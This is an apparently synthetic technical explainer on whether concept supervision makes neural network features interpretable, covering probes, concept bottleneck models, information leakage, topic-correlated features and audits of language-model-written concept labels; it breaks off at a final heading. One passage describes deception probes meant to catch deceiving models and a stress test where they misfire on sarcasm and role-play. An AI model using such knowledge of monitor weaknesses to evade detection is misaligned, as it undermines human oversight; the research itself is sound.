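# Does concept supervision make the internal features of neural networks interpretable, or only correlated with topics?

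## What concept supervision is, and how a feature can track a topic instead

Concept supervision is a way of training a neural network so that some of its internal features match concepts a person can name, such as "black wings", "throwing" or "sarcastic tone". Ordinary training corrects only the network's final answer, and the numbers it computes along the way have no names. Concept supervision adds concept labels to the training examples and a term to the training objective that penalises mismatches between chosen features and those labels. It aims to let people understand and correct the network's workings. However, if much of the throwing in a collection of videos happens in baseball, a feature might match the label "throwing" only because it represents baseball.

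A network's *hidden representation* is the vector of numbers it computes between its input and its output. For example, a photograph enters as pixels, each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last layer turns its list into the name of a bird. A feature is one number in one of these lists, or a weighted sum of several. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a plain-language description of what the variable represents. The pairing is the useful part of the definition because the description may not fit the variable, even if each is good on its own.

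### A probe, an added loss, a bottleneck

Researchers use concept labels in three ways, which differ in how far the labels reach into the network.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a concept label from a network's hidden representations. A researcher runs labelled inputs through a finished network, records the representations, and trains the classifier on them without changing the network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that this requires a labelling function, which supplies the concept's value for every input, and that a linear classifier locates the concept as a direction in the hidden representation. A probe detects correlation. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for part of speech that works by detecting how common a word is, since the two are correlated.

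An *auxiliary concept loss* trains the network to predict the concepts from its hidden representation while it learns its main task, so the labels shape the representation. But the concept predictions remain a side output. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that editing these predictions does not change the main answer, because the network does not use them to compute it.

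In its plain form, a *concept bottleneck model* computes its answer from concept predictions alone. One part, g, predicts the concepts from the input x, and another part, f, computes the answer from those predictions, so the output is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues built such models for a dataset of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The models got about 3% of the attribute labels wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on an ordinary network. Training on the labels makes them easier to predict, but showing what the features represent takes a further argument.

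The general training loss is

L = L_task + λ·L_concept

where L_task measures errors on the main task, L_concept measures disagreement between the chosen features and the concept labels, and λ sets how much the second kind of error costs relative to the first. The formula covers both the auxiliary loss and a bottleneck whose two parts train together. A probe minimises L_concept alone, with the network frozen.

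Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train bottlenecks. In *independent* training, g learns to predict the concepts from the inputs, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. f receives g's predictions only at test time. In *sequential* training, g is trained first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones. In *joint* training, both parts minimise L together. Joint training approaches training the ordinary network as λ goes to zero, and sequential training as λ grows without limit. On the birds, the species error rate was 24.0% for independent, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint training, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

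Joint training recovers accuracy because the task can reshape the concept features. This also allows leakage, in which a concept's representation carries information beyond the concept's true value. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is useful when the labelled concepts do not cover the task. With a small λ, features can drift far from their concepts. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) lowered λ on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes and found that task accuracy stayed nearly perfect while agreement with the true concepts fell to chance.

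A larger λ fixes that problem but not the one about baseball. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. A detector trained on concept labels may then use the background as evidence for "wings", because the background fits those labels just as well as the wings do.

### Where the labels come from

In the early work, annotators marked the bird photographs with attributes, and radiologists graded the knee x-rays in Koh and colleagues' other experiment. The bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". This removes noise, but it also makes the label depend only on the species, so a feature that recognises the right set of species can predict the label perfectly without carrying any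 information about the wings in the picture.

Annotating every image by hand is expensive, and most newer work avoids it. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to propose the concepts. They asked it to list the most important features for recognising each class, the broader categories the class belongs to, and the things "most commonly seen around" it. The last question explicitly requests context, though for the birds they used only the question about important features. They replaced human labels with CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into vectors whose product scores how well an image and a text match. Training then pushes each feature to rise and fall with CLIP's score for its concept across the whole dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues also dropped any concept whose feature followed the scores too loosely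 on held-out images, but this tests whether the feature agrees with CLIP, not whether it matches what is in the picture.

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks, finds a general shift toward pretrained language and vision-language models. These models now choose the concepts and fix what they mean, which the survey calls semantics, and connect each concept to patterns in the data, which it calls grounding. *TraCE* (2026), a recent video method, improves the semantics by drawing its vocabulary from a language model that processes the training videos, whereas earlier methods used only the names of the action classes. It still relies on similarity scores between video and text for grounding. For written text, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag passages under separate headings, which for web pages include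 topic, purpose and tone.

Mistakes in such labels do the most harm when they are consistent. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that random errors can cancel out over a dataset, but if a labelling model always predicts "sky" and "clouds" together, the features learn that error. Labelling a concept as present wherever its usual topic appears would be a consistent error.

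### Throwing and baseball

Take 1,000 video clips, half of which show baseball. Throwing occurs in most of the baseball clips and in few of the others:

| | Throwing | No throwing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Other clips | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Suppose training produces a feature named "throwing" that detects only baseball. It is active on the 450 baseball clips with throwing and inactive on the 450 other clips without it, so it matches the label on 900 of 1,000 clips, a concept accuracy of 90%. On a test set where throwing and baseball are independent, with 250 clips for each combination, it is right on 500 of 1,000, the same as random guessing.

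A feature that does detect throwing, but is wrong about one clip in ten whatever the setting, also scores 90% on the original clips, and it scores 90% on the independent ones too. So the usual measure, accuracy on held-out clips from the same collection, cannot distinguish a feature that tracks the topic from one that detects the concept somewhat unreliably. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can have high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

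When the labels are correct, the concept loss favors a flawless throwing detector over the baseball feature. It penalizes the baseball feature on the 50 baseball clips without throwing and the 50 other clips with throwing, and it doesn't penalize the detector at all. Only those 100 clips distinguish the two features, so their labels determine which one the loss favors. Suppose a language model wrote the labels and marked "throwing" on every baseball clip and no others. The baseball feature would then score 100%, the flawless throwing detector would score 90%, and a larger λ would push training harder toward the wrong feature.

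A feature can also track a mixture of the concept and the topic. An argument in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) applies directly here. Let T be 1 when a clip contains throwing and 0 otherwise, let N be 1 when it shows baseball and 0 otherwise, and let the feature compute T + 0.5·N. Clips with throwing score 1 or 1.5, and clips without it score 0 or 0.5. Any threshold between 0.5 and 1 separates them perfectly, even on clips where throwing and baseball are independent. But baseball adds half a point to the score, so the score changes when the sport changes and the throwing does not. This feature would still pass the balanced test that the pure baseball feature failed.

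Such mixtures occur in language models. Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review is positive about the service, using data where opinions of the service and the food mostly agreed. Among probes for Google's Gemma-2-9B with statistically equivalent accuracy, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by between 25% and 63% of the average gap between positive and negative reviews.

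### Driving the output and deserving the name

Calling a feature interpretable involves two claims, which Madsen and colleagues name separately. *Causal faithfulness* means that the feature affects the output in the way the explanation says. By their definition, the feature must be part of the computation that produces the output, the explanation must predict how much the output changes when someone alters the feature, and training must have prepared the model for that kind of alteration. *Semantic faithfulness* means that the name accurately describes what the feature encodes, and that the named features together account for enough of the output to be worth reading.

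A feature can be causally faithful and still have the wrong name. Suppose a bottleneck model classifies clips as sports broadcasts or not, and one of its inputs is the "throwing" feature that detects baseball. Turning the feature down lowers the "sports broadcast" score by exactly the amount its weight predicts, but a user who concludes that the model relies on throwing is mistaken. Madsen and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which edits to a variable named "sports" have the predicted effect, but the name is incomplete because the variable also carries hidden information about gender.

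Schmalwasser and colleagues filled the concept layer of image classifiers with random projections, which don't represent any concept, and found that the classifiers could still reach competitive accuracy. All of these random features lie on the path to the output. The classifiers can perform well partly because enough random projections preserve most of the information in the original representation, so the final classifier can recover what it needs. Good task performance is therefore poor evidence that the features in a bottleneck are named correctly.

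Conversely, a feature can correctly detect the concept it is named after but have no effect on the model's main answer. For example, an auxiliary output might detect throwing correctly in any setting while the main answer depends on the colour of the grass. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found something close to this in an image model trained to count squares and rectangles. In the final layers, a linear probe could predict the total count from the part of the representation belonging to a single object, with over 90% accuracy. But when they replaced that part with the same part from an image with a different count, the model's answer did not change. In the middle layers, the probe predicted the count poorly, but replacing the same part changed the answer.

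Language models show the same gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) often finds that a linear readout from Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, recovers the category above a given concept in a hierarchy, while the direction behind the readout only weakly controls the words the model predicts. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained some models on tasks that required a given grammatical property, such as tense, and others on tasks that didn't. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

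A bottleneck largely settles the causal claim by construction, because the output has no other source of information. It does not support the semantic claim, which depends entirely on the labels and on what else in the data happens to fit them.

### Concepts that are topics

Some concepts are themselves topics, so a feature that tracks the topic also tracks the concept. Madsen and colleagues cover broad themes such as sports and politics, narrower ones such as state elections, and also formal tone, sarcasm and step-by-step reasoning. If the concept is "baseball", a feature that detects baseball is correctly named. A feature named "state elections" may still respond to politics in general, but confusing a topic with a broader one would usually do less harm to a user than confusing a concept such as sarcasm with a topic.

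The distinction matters for actions, relations, tone, intent and the parts of things, which all occur within a topic but are not the topic itself. Knab and colleagues mention a detector for "outdoors" that responds to grass. Such an error would probably do the most harm with intent, because researchers want to use probes to catch models that deceive. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind research on misaligned AI, describes a stress test of existing deception probes on harmless text: sarcasm, games in which only wrong answers count, and a model reciting a deceptive line as if rehearsing a part. The probes often fired on this text, which had the falsehoods and phrasing that usually accompany deception but no intent to deceive.

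## Theory: why fitting concept labels does not fix what a feature means

A concept loss compares a feature with its labels only on the training examples. Two features that make the same predictions on those examples therefore get the same loss, even if they behave differently on other inputs. If every baseball clip in a collection contained throwing and no other clip did, a baseball detector and a throwing detector would both minimize the loss, as would many mixtures of the two. Adding more clips that follow the same pattern would not change this.

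Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to *From Isolation to Entanglement* that, without further assumptions, no method can separate two concepts that always occur together, though in principle a couple of examples where one occurs without the other are enough. The 1,000 clips described earlier contain 100 such examples. Whether those are enough in practice depends on how well the network can detect a throw.

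### The topic as evidence for the concept

The usual concept loss is cross-entropy. The model turns its feature into a probability for the label, and the loss on each clip is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer, measured in bits. A feature that detects only baseball does best by assigning throwing a probability of 0.9 in baseball clips and 0.1 elsewhere. Its average loss is then

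h(0.1) = −0.1·log₂(0.1) − 0.9·log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits per clip,

where h is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with the given probability. Half of the clips contain throwing, so without any feature the uncertainty is a full bit. The baseball feature therefore carries 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits about throwing. A throwing detector that errs on one clip in ten, whatever the setting, carries exactly the same amount.

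With correct labels, a perfect throwing detector has zero loss and beats both the imperfect detector and the baseball feature. But throws are sometimes blurred or out of frame, so suppose the imperfect detector is the best that the visual evidence allows. We can score each clip by adding the detector's output to the baseball feature's, which gives 0, 1 or 2. When the two disagree, the score is 1 and the chance of throwing is 50%.

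| Feature | Loss, correct labels | Loss, "throwing" on every baseball clip and no other | Accuracy when throwing and baseball are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless throwing detector | 0 | 0.47 | 100% |
| Baseball only | 0.47 | 0 | 50% |
| Throwing detector, wrong on 10% | 0.47 | 0.68 | 90% |
| Sum of the imperfect detector and baseball | 0.26 | 0.18 | 70% |

Adding the topic cuts the loss on correct labels from 0.47 to 0.26 bits. Accuracy stays at 90% on the original clips (with ties broken at random) but falls from 90% to 70% on the independent clips. So when the concept is hard to see, a feature trained on correct labels can still depend on the topic, because the topic is real evidence for the label and a network that minimises the loss should use it.

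In the third column, a language model working from captions again marks throwing on every baseball clip and no other. The flawless detector is then penalized 0.47 bits per clip because it is right about the 100 unusual clips, which the labels get wrong. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez warn that enforcing noisy labels too strictly can carry the labelling errors into the bottleneck.

Mueller and colleagues tested how well supervised methods recover concepts that are correlated with each other. They generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar that fixed each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and then made pairs of values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occur together more often. Probes on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, recovered the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, and less well beyond it. Throwing and baseball are above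 that level in the clips, with a correlation of 0.8. One unsupervised method held steady up to complete correlation. It uses no concept labels and learns from the differences between a model's representations of paired inputs in which concepts shift.

### What correct labels can guarantee

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, counted how many wrong solutions fit the data perfectly. In their main example, a network sees two handwritten digits and must say whether their sum is odd. It should recognise both digits and add them, but it also gets every answer right if its "digit" features only register whether each digit is odd. With digits from 0 to 4 and the addition rule built in, there are 64 wrong ways of reading the digits that still give the right answers. If the network also has to learn the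 rule, there are about 100,000 wrong combinations of concepts and rule. They prove that if there are no wrong deterministic solutions, then under some assumptions about the data and the model, any model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and rule.

Those counts are for training on final answers alone. Concept labels help a great deal, and correct labels for all the concepts that generate the input provably rule out the wrong readings. This is the strongest theoretical result in favour of concept supervision, but its conditions are hard to meet. In the video example, it would require labels for baseball as well as throwing, and they would have to be based on the clip's contents rather than its caption.

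Even if a model's concept features are correct, the part that turns them into an answer may go wrong. If two concepts are strongly correlated, that part can rely on either. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck on three kinds of digit pair (both odd, both even, and odd followed by even) and tested it on even followed by odd. With full concept labels, its F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.97 on the familiar kinds of pair and 0.40 on the new one. When they also trained the answer-producing part directly on the true concepts, the score on new pairs rose to 0.97.

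### Extra information beside the concept

A feature can detect throwing perfectly and still carry other information. Definitions of this leakage use mutual information. I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero if the two are independent. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, Cⱼ the true value of some other concept, and Y the correct answer to the main task. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the two forms as

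- inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)
- task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y)

The right-hand sides account for the information that true concepts carry about each other and about the task. Knowing that a clip contains throwing already gives 0.53 bits about whether it shows baseball, so a "throwing" feature with 0.53 bits about baseball is not necessarily leaking. The mixture T + 0.5·N described earlier identifies every baseball clip, so it carries a full bit about baseball and leaks 0.47 bits.

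Leakage is easy to hide because most models pass on a continuous score for each concept. A yes-or-no value holds at most one bit, but a number between 0 and 1 can carry more. For example, a model could score throws in baseball at 0.95 and other throws at 0.85. Both count as "throwing" at a threshold of 0.5, so concept accuracy is unaffected, but the rest of the model can still use the difference to identify the sport. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that tells dogs from cats using the concepts "head" and "tail". Dogs and cats have both parts, so the concepts themselves cannot separate them, but the classifier can still tell them apart if their concept probabilities differ slightly.

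This can happen even if training does not specifically encourage it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) points out that computing concept scores amounts to projecting the input onto a smaller space, which preserves some of the input's structure. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes most of the room for that structure, though Sun and colleagues describe an early demonstration where adding meaningless yes-or-no concepts still improved accuracy.

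Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace the problem to the training objective in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The concept loss trains Ĉⱼ to contain all the information about Cⱼ by raising I(Ĉⱼ;Cⱼ), but it has no term that removes other information. In the worst case, Ĉⱼ could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss perfectly, provided that the concept can be read from that encoding. A bottleneck model computes its output only from the concept features, but those features may carry almost any information about the input.

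Their remedy adds a penalty on I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information the feature gives about the input X once the concept's true value is known. If this is zero, two inputs with the same concept value produce the same distribution of feature values. In practice, the feature for a yes-or-no concept has a fixed target of +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. The model also adds random noise to each feature, which blurs any small differences that remain. A weight, γ, sets the strength of the penalty.

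Almudévar and colleagues measured the effect by withholding some known properties of the images from the concept labels. They estimated how much the representation reduced uncertainty about each withheld property, beyond what the labelled concepts revealed. The table gives this reduction as a share of the total uncertainty, for properties relevant to the task.

| Dataset | Withheld information, ordinary bottleneck | Withheld information, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
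|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects in varied positions) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Ordinary bottlenecks kept information irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, for example, the representation reduced uncertainty about the scene's orientation by 20.6%. Even the weakest penalty removed this information completely. The penalties hardly affected concept accuracy, and on the three photographic datasets the strongest one lowered it by at most half a percentage point.

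The remedy works much less well on photographs than on synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed only about a twentieth of the withheld information. CIFAR-10 is the closest case to current practice because its concepts came from the list that Oikarinen and colleagues obtained from GPT-3. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on highly varied data.

### Measuring leakage

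The true mutual information is rarely available, so researchers estimate it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a concepts-task leakage score for each concept:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y))

H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the task's answer, so the score runs from 0 to 1. If the feature is less informative than the true concept, the score is 0, because that indicates poor learning rather than leakage. A second score measures interconcept leakage by comparing pairs of learned features with the corresponding pairs of true concepts in the same way.

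Parisini and colleagues then looked for models that score the same on ordinary metrics but differ in other ways. On pictures of 3D shapes, two models trained with different λ both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model did as well as a classifier trained on true concepts, and the second fell 67 percentage points short. The second had been relying on extra information in its concept scores, which the replacement removed. Its leakage scores were also higher. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between the CTL score and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49, on images of skin lesions, to 0.84.

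They also traced leakage to several choices in a model's design. Weak concept supervision increases leakage, but raising λ reduces it only to a floor, and very large values can make training fail. Leakage also increases when concept scores can carry more information than the concept needs. Removing some of the concept labels increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Giving the model a final layer too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9, because the concept features then did part of the computation that the layer couldn't. In concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, stronger concept supervision instead increased the information each vector carried about other concepts.

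Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure the information about the answer that the learned concepts add to the true ones:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

Here C and Ĉ stand for all the concepts together. One classifier predicts Y from the true concepts, another predicts it from both the true and the learned concepts, and the difference between their losses estimates the leakage. On synthetic data with 30 planted levels of leakage, the estimates generally fell as the planted level fell. They depended heavily on the type of classifier, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be. In a preliminary test on trained bottlenecks, leakage fell as λ rose.

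The two approaches can disagree. Suppose the task is to find clips that show both baseball and throwing, and the feature named "throwing" detects only baseball. By symmetry, baseball and throwing are equally informative about the answer. The CTL score compares amounts of information, so it is zero even though the feature detects the wrong concept. Makonnen and colleagues' measure gives 0.23 bits, because knowing whether a clip shows baseball still helps predict the answer once the true value of throwing is known.

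A model can also score low because it ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL score of 0.002 for an energy-based bottleneck and 0.052 for an ordinary one. It explains that the energy-based model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images so that they carry no information about the images or the answers, then retrains the model. Any remaining accuracy must come from something other than the concepts. The label-free design of Oikarinen and colleagues leaked strongly on this test and on a companion test that supplies the true concepts, because its final layer uses class information in the continuous concept scores.

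### When the labelled concepts are not enough

Almudévar and colleagues' table also contains the best argument for tolerating leakage. On MPI3D, removing it cut task accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9%, because the labelled concepts reveal little about the object's shape, which the model had to predict. They accept the drop as a sign that the model has stopped relying on unnamed information. Espinosa Zarlenga, by contrast, argues for tolerating leakage when the concept set is incomplete. A set is incomplete when I(Y;X|C) is clearly above zero, meaning that the input contains information about the answer that the labelled concepts lack. For example, a classifier cannot reliably recognise reptiles if nobody labelled "scales". No training method can recover that information from the concepts alone, so a model has to leak some of it or lose accuracy. With 22 of the 112 bird attributes, one leaky model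 identified 73% of species, compared with 48% for a bottleneck without leakage.

What matters, on this view, is where the extra information sits. Espinosa Zarlenga splits each concept representation Ĉᵢ into C̄ᵢ, the part that changes when a user sets the concept by hand, and a residual Rᵢ. R is the collection of all the residuals, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

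- *sufficiency*: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)
- *localisation*: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the residuals contain all the information the task needs that the labelled concepts lack. Localisation means that the adjustable part of a concept's representation, given everything else in the model, contributes as much to the answer as the true concept does given the other true concepts. If the residuals also contained a copy of "throwing", the adjustable part would contribute too little, and setting it by hand might not change the answer.

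Sufficiency is fairly easy to train for. Set every concept to its true value during training and minimise the task loss. If the final part of the model is flexible enough, and setting a concept leaves the residuals alone, the lowest achievable loss is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so reducing the loss means increasing the information in the residuals. Localisation has no comparable guarantee, but Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it occurs because neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and using the value just supplied is simpler than hiding a second copy. Interventions can still fail when both conditions hold, because the final part of the model must also use the information properly. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) restates the conditions as measurable gaps for models with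 a separate block of residual features.

In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may encode clues about spread in its "grade" score. A doctor who corrects the grade then also erases those clues. With benign leakage, the clues would be stored in a residual and survive the correction. But the doctor still could not see them, and a user who needs the complete reason for a recommendation would be no better off. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage explains the right answer just as incompletely and gets more answers wrong. That seems correct for a user who wants accurate predictions and some control over them, but it is less convincing for one who wants to rule out a particular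 hidden influence.

### Wrong information in the concept's place

A leaky feature encodes extra information along with the concept, whereas a topical correlate encodes the topic instead of the concept. For example, the mixture T + 0.5·N leaks but still detects throwing, while the baseball feature does not detect throwing at all.

Leakage measures sometimes detect that a feature tracks a correlated topic instead of its labelled concept. Suppose the labels are correct and "baseball" is one of the labelled concepts. The baseball feature then carries 1 bit of information about baseball, while true throwing carries only 0.53 bits, and the excess counts as inter-concept leakage. If throwing and baseball always occur together in the evaluation data, however, the two quantities are equal and the measured leakage is zero.

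It is also zero if the caption-based labels serve as the true values of C. The baseball feature then matches its "concept" exactly, so Almudévar and colleagues' penalty has nothing to remove. A model built on that feature could also satisfy both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions. All of these methods define the concept by its labels, so a feature can be free of leakage and still have the wrong name. The results that address topical correlates are Mueller and colleagues' on when correlated concepts can be separated and Bortolotti and colleagues' on when a perfect fit implies the right concepts.

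Espinosa Zarlenga treats shortcut learning, in which a model exploits spurious correlations, as a general problem of neural networks that researchers should study separately from leakage. Others use "leakage" for both problems. For instance, *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) describes concept leakage as spurious information that effectively leads a model to learn the wrong concepts. Readers who see a claim of low leakage therefore have to check which problem it refers to and where the reference labels came from.

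## Audits of concept labels written by language models

A baseball detector can match "throwing" labels perfectly if the labels actually mark baseball, so it makes sense to check the labels before the features. Madsen and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they made their labels with Atlas, their pipeline that supplied the concepts for their language model Steerling-8B.

### How Atlas makes its labels

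Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages. The documents included web pages, academic and reference works, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. They added whole sentences to each passage until it reached 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 256 in mathematics and code. An open language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, then tagged each passage. The tags for a passage about a fishing trip in a Pokémon cartoon included "anime" and "adventure" for the subject, "storytelling" for the purpose, "lighthearted" for the tone, and "lure use" as a minor detail.

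This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. The researchers converted each distinct tag into a vector and grouped the vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing dog" and "missing pet incident" would ideally fall in the same cluster. Mistral rated the coherence of every cluster, and about 17,000 scored too low to keep. It then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each of the rest. After the researchers merged near-duplicates, about 33,606 concepts remained. Adding about 80 tones, 38 demographic references and 8 categories related to alignment brought the total to 33,732.

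Finally, they trained a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million of the tagged passages and used it to label about 11 billion passages containing 1.5 trillion tokens. Steerling-8B therefore learned from the annotator's predictions of another model's tags.

These labels favour topics partly because each label applies to a whole passage. "Throwing" on a 150-token passage means that a throw occurs somewhere in it, so the label fits mentions of the innings and the score as well as it fits the throw. The annotator may add to the problem because it compresses each passage into a single vector before comparing it with the content concepts, and that vector probably captures the general subject better than a detail in one clause. Madsen and colleagues chose short passages to limit this effect, since labels for whole documents tend to merge several ideas into a coarse summary.

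The other property is that Atlas records only positives. In the example of 1,000 clips, the 50 baseball clips without throwing are half of the evidence against the baseball feature. Under positive-only labelling, they would be indistinguishable from clips in which the tagger overlooked a throw, because neither would have a "throwing" label. The annotator's training loss discourages overconfident predictions on unlabelled passages, but the labels don't show which of those passages lack the concept.

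This may not matter much for most of the library, because most of the concepts are topics, and a passage about algebra is usually about algebra throughout. Madsen and colleagues arranged the concepts under the Library of Congress Classification, a scheme for sorting books by subject, with 38% under science and 15% each under technology and the social sciences. The labels are more doubtful for actions and for the 80 or so tones.

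### Relevance ratings

To check the labels, Madsen and colleagues had Mistral rate how well each one fitted its passage, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central).

| Labels | Pairs of label and passage | Mean rating | Rated 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 | 97.5% |
| Concepts derived from the tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 | 98.0% |
| Concepts the annotator predicted for new passages | 4.93 million | 2.94 | 95.5% of passage averages |

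Madsen and colleagues counted a rating of 2 as a success, which the judge's instructions define as a tangential relation, with a minimal connection or only a surface-level mention. The label "throwing" on a baseball passage that never describes a throw could plausibly get a 2 and pass. They deliberately chose this low threshold because they wanted the tags to miss as little as possible and could merge or discard the excess later. But the labels used for training come from the annotator, and average slightly below 3, the rating for "moderately present". The judge also rated only the labels that a passage had received, so the ratings don't measure how many concepts the labels missed.

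Another difficulty is that the same model wrote the tags and concept names and then judged them. If Mistral associates throwing with baseball strongly enough to tag throwing where it doesn't occur, it may approve the tag for the same reason. Human annotators rated a sample of 50 passages about 0.4 points higher than the judge did. This is some evidence against a lenient judge, but the sample is small for a library of this size.

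The same worry applies when language models describe the internal parts of other models. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out that a high score given to such a description by a second language model may reflect that model's own skill at matching patterns. They also report that the descriptions are often too broad or generic, the kind of error that replaces a concept with its topic.

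### Naming concepts from word lists

A language model can write a fluent name for a cluster of tags that have nothing in common, and then rate that name as coherent. Madsen and colleagues therefore tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they compiled a list of "lifted words", the words most over-represented in passages with that concept's label:

lift(w,c) = P(w|c) / P(w)

The lift of a word w for a concept c is P(w|c)/P(w), where P(w|c) is the word's frequency in passages labelled with c and P(w) is its frequency in all passages. A word that is three times as common in the labelled passages as in all passages has a lift of 3. A minimum-frequency rule excluded rare words.

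Nine people first saw only the word lists. They wrote a name for each list and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They found one in 55% of the 303 responses, rated the words borderline in 27%, and judged them incoherent in 17%.

Eight people then rated how well names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written each name. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, and names that other participants had written averaged 3.50. Madsen and colleagues also included the names of other concepts as distractors. Names with a similar meaning averaged 2.72, and names from nearby in the subject classification averaged 2.08.

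This is good evidence that the names suit the word lists. People preferred Mistral's names to names that other people had written from the lists, even though Mistral had written its names from the tags. The advantage was larger for lists with more coherent words (about 0.5 points, compared with 0.2 for the least coherent lists), which suggests that its names describe real patterns.

But no one in this study read a passage, and a concept's word list can look almost the same whether its labels follow the concept or the topic. Suppose the 1,000 clips are written passages instead. The word "inning" appears in 40% of the baseball passages and nowhere else, and "throw" appears in 60% of the passages that contain throwing and nowhere else.

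| Word | Lift with correct "throwing" labels | Lift with "throwing" on every baseball passage and no other |
|---|---|---|
| throw | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| inning | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Both words would be near the top of either list, and a reader would probably think "throwing" fits both lists about equally well. The distractors don't test for this confusion, because they are close to the true name in meaning or subject, whereas throwing and baseball are related because they tend to occur together. A topic might have an advantage in this test, because it has its own vocabulary. Sarcasm has few words of its own, so its list might consist mostly of words for subjects that people are sarcastic about.

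Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the names with word lists, not with the source documents. They also say the study validates the way Atlas names concepts, not every individual concept.

### Machine labels compared with expert labels

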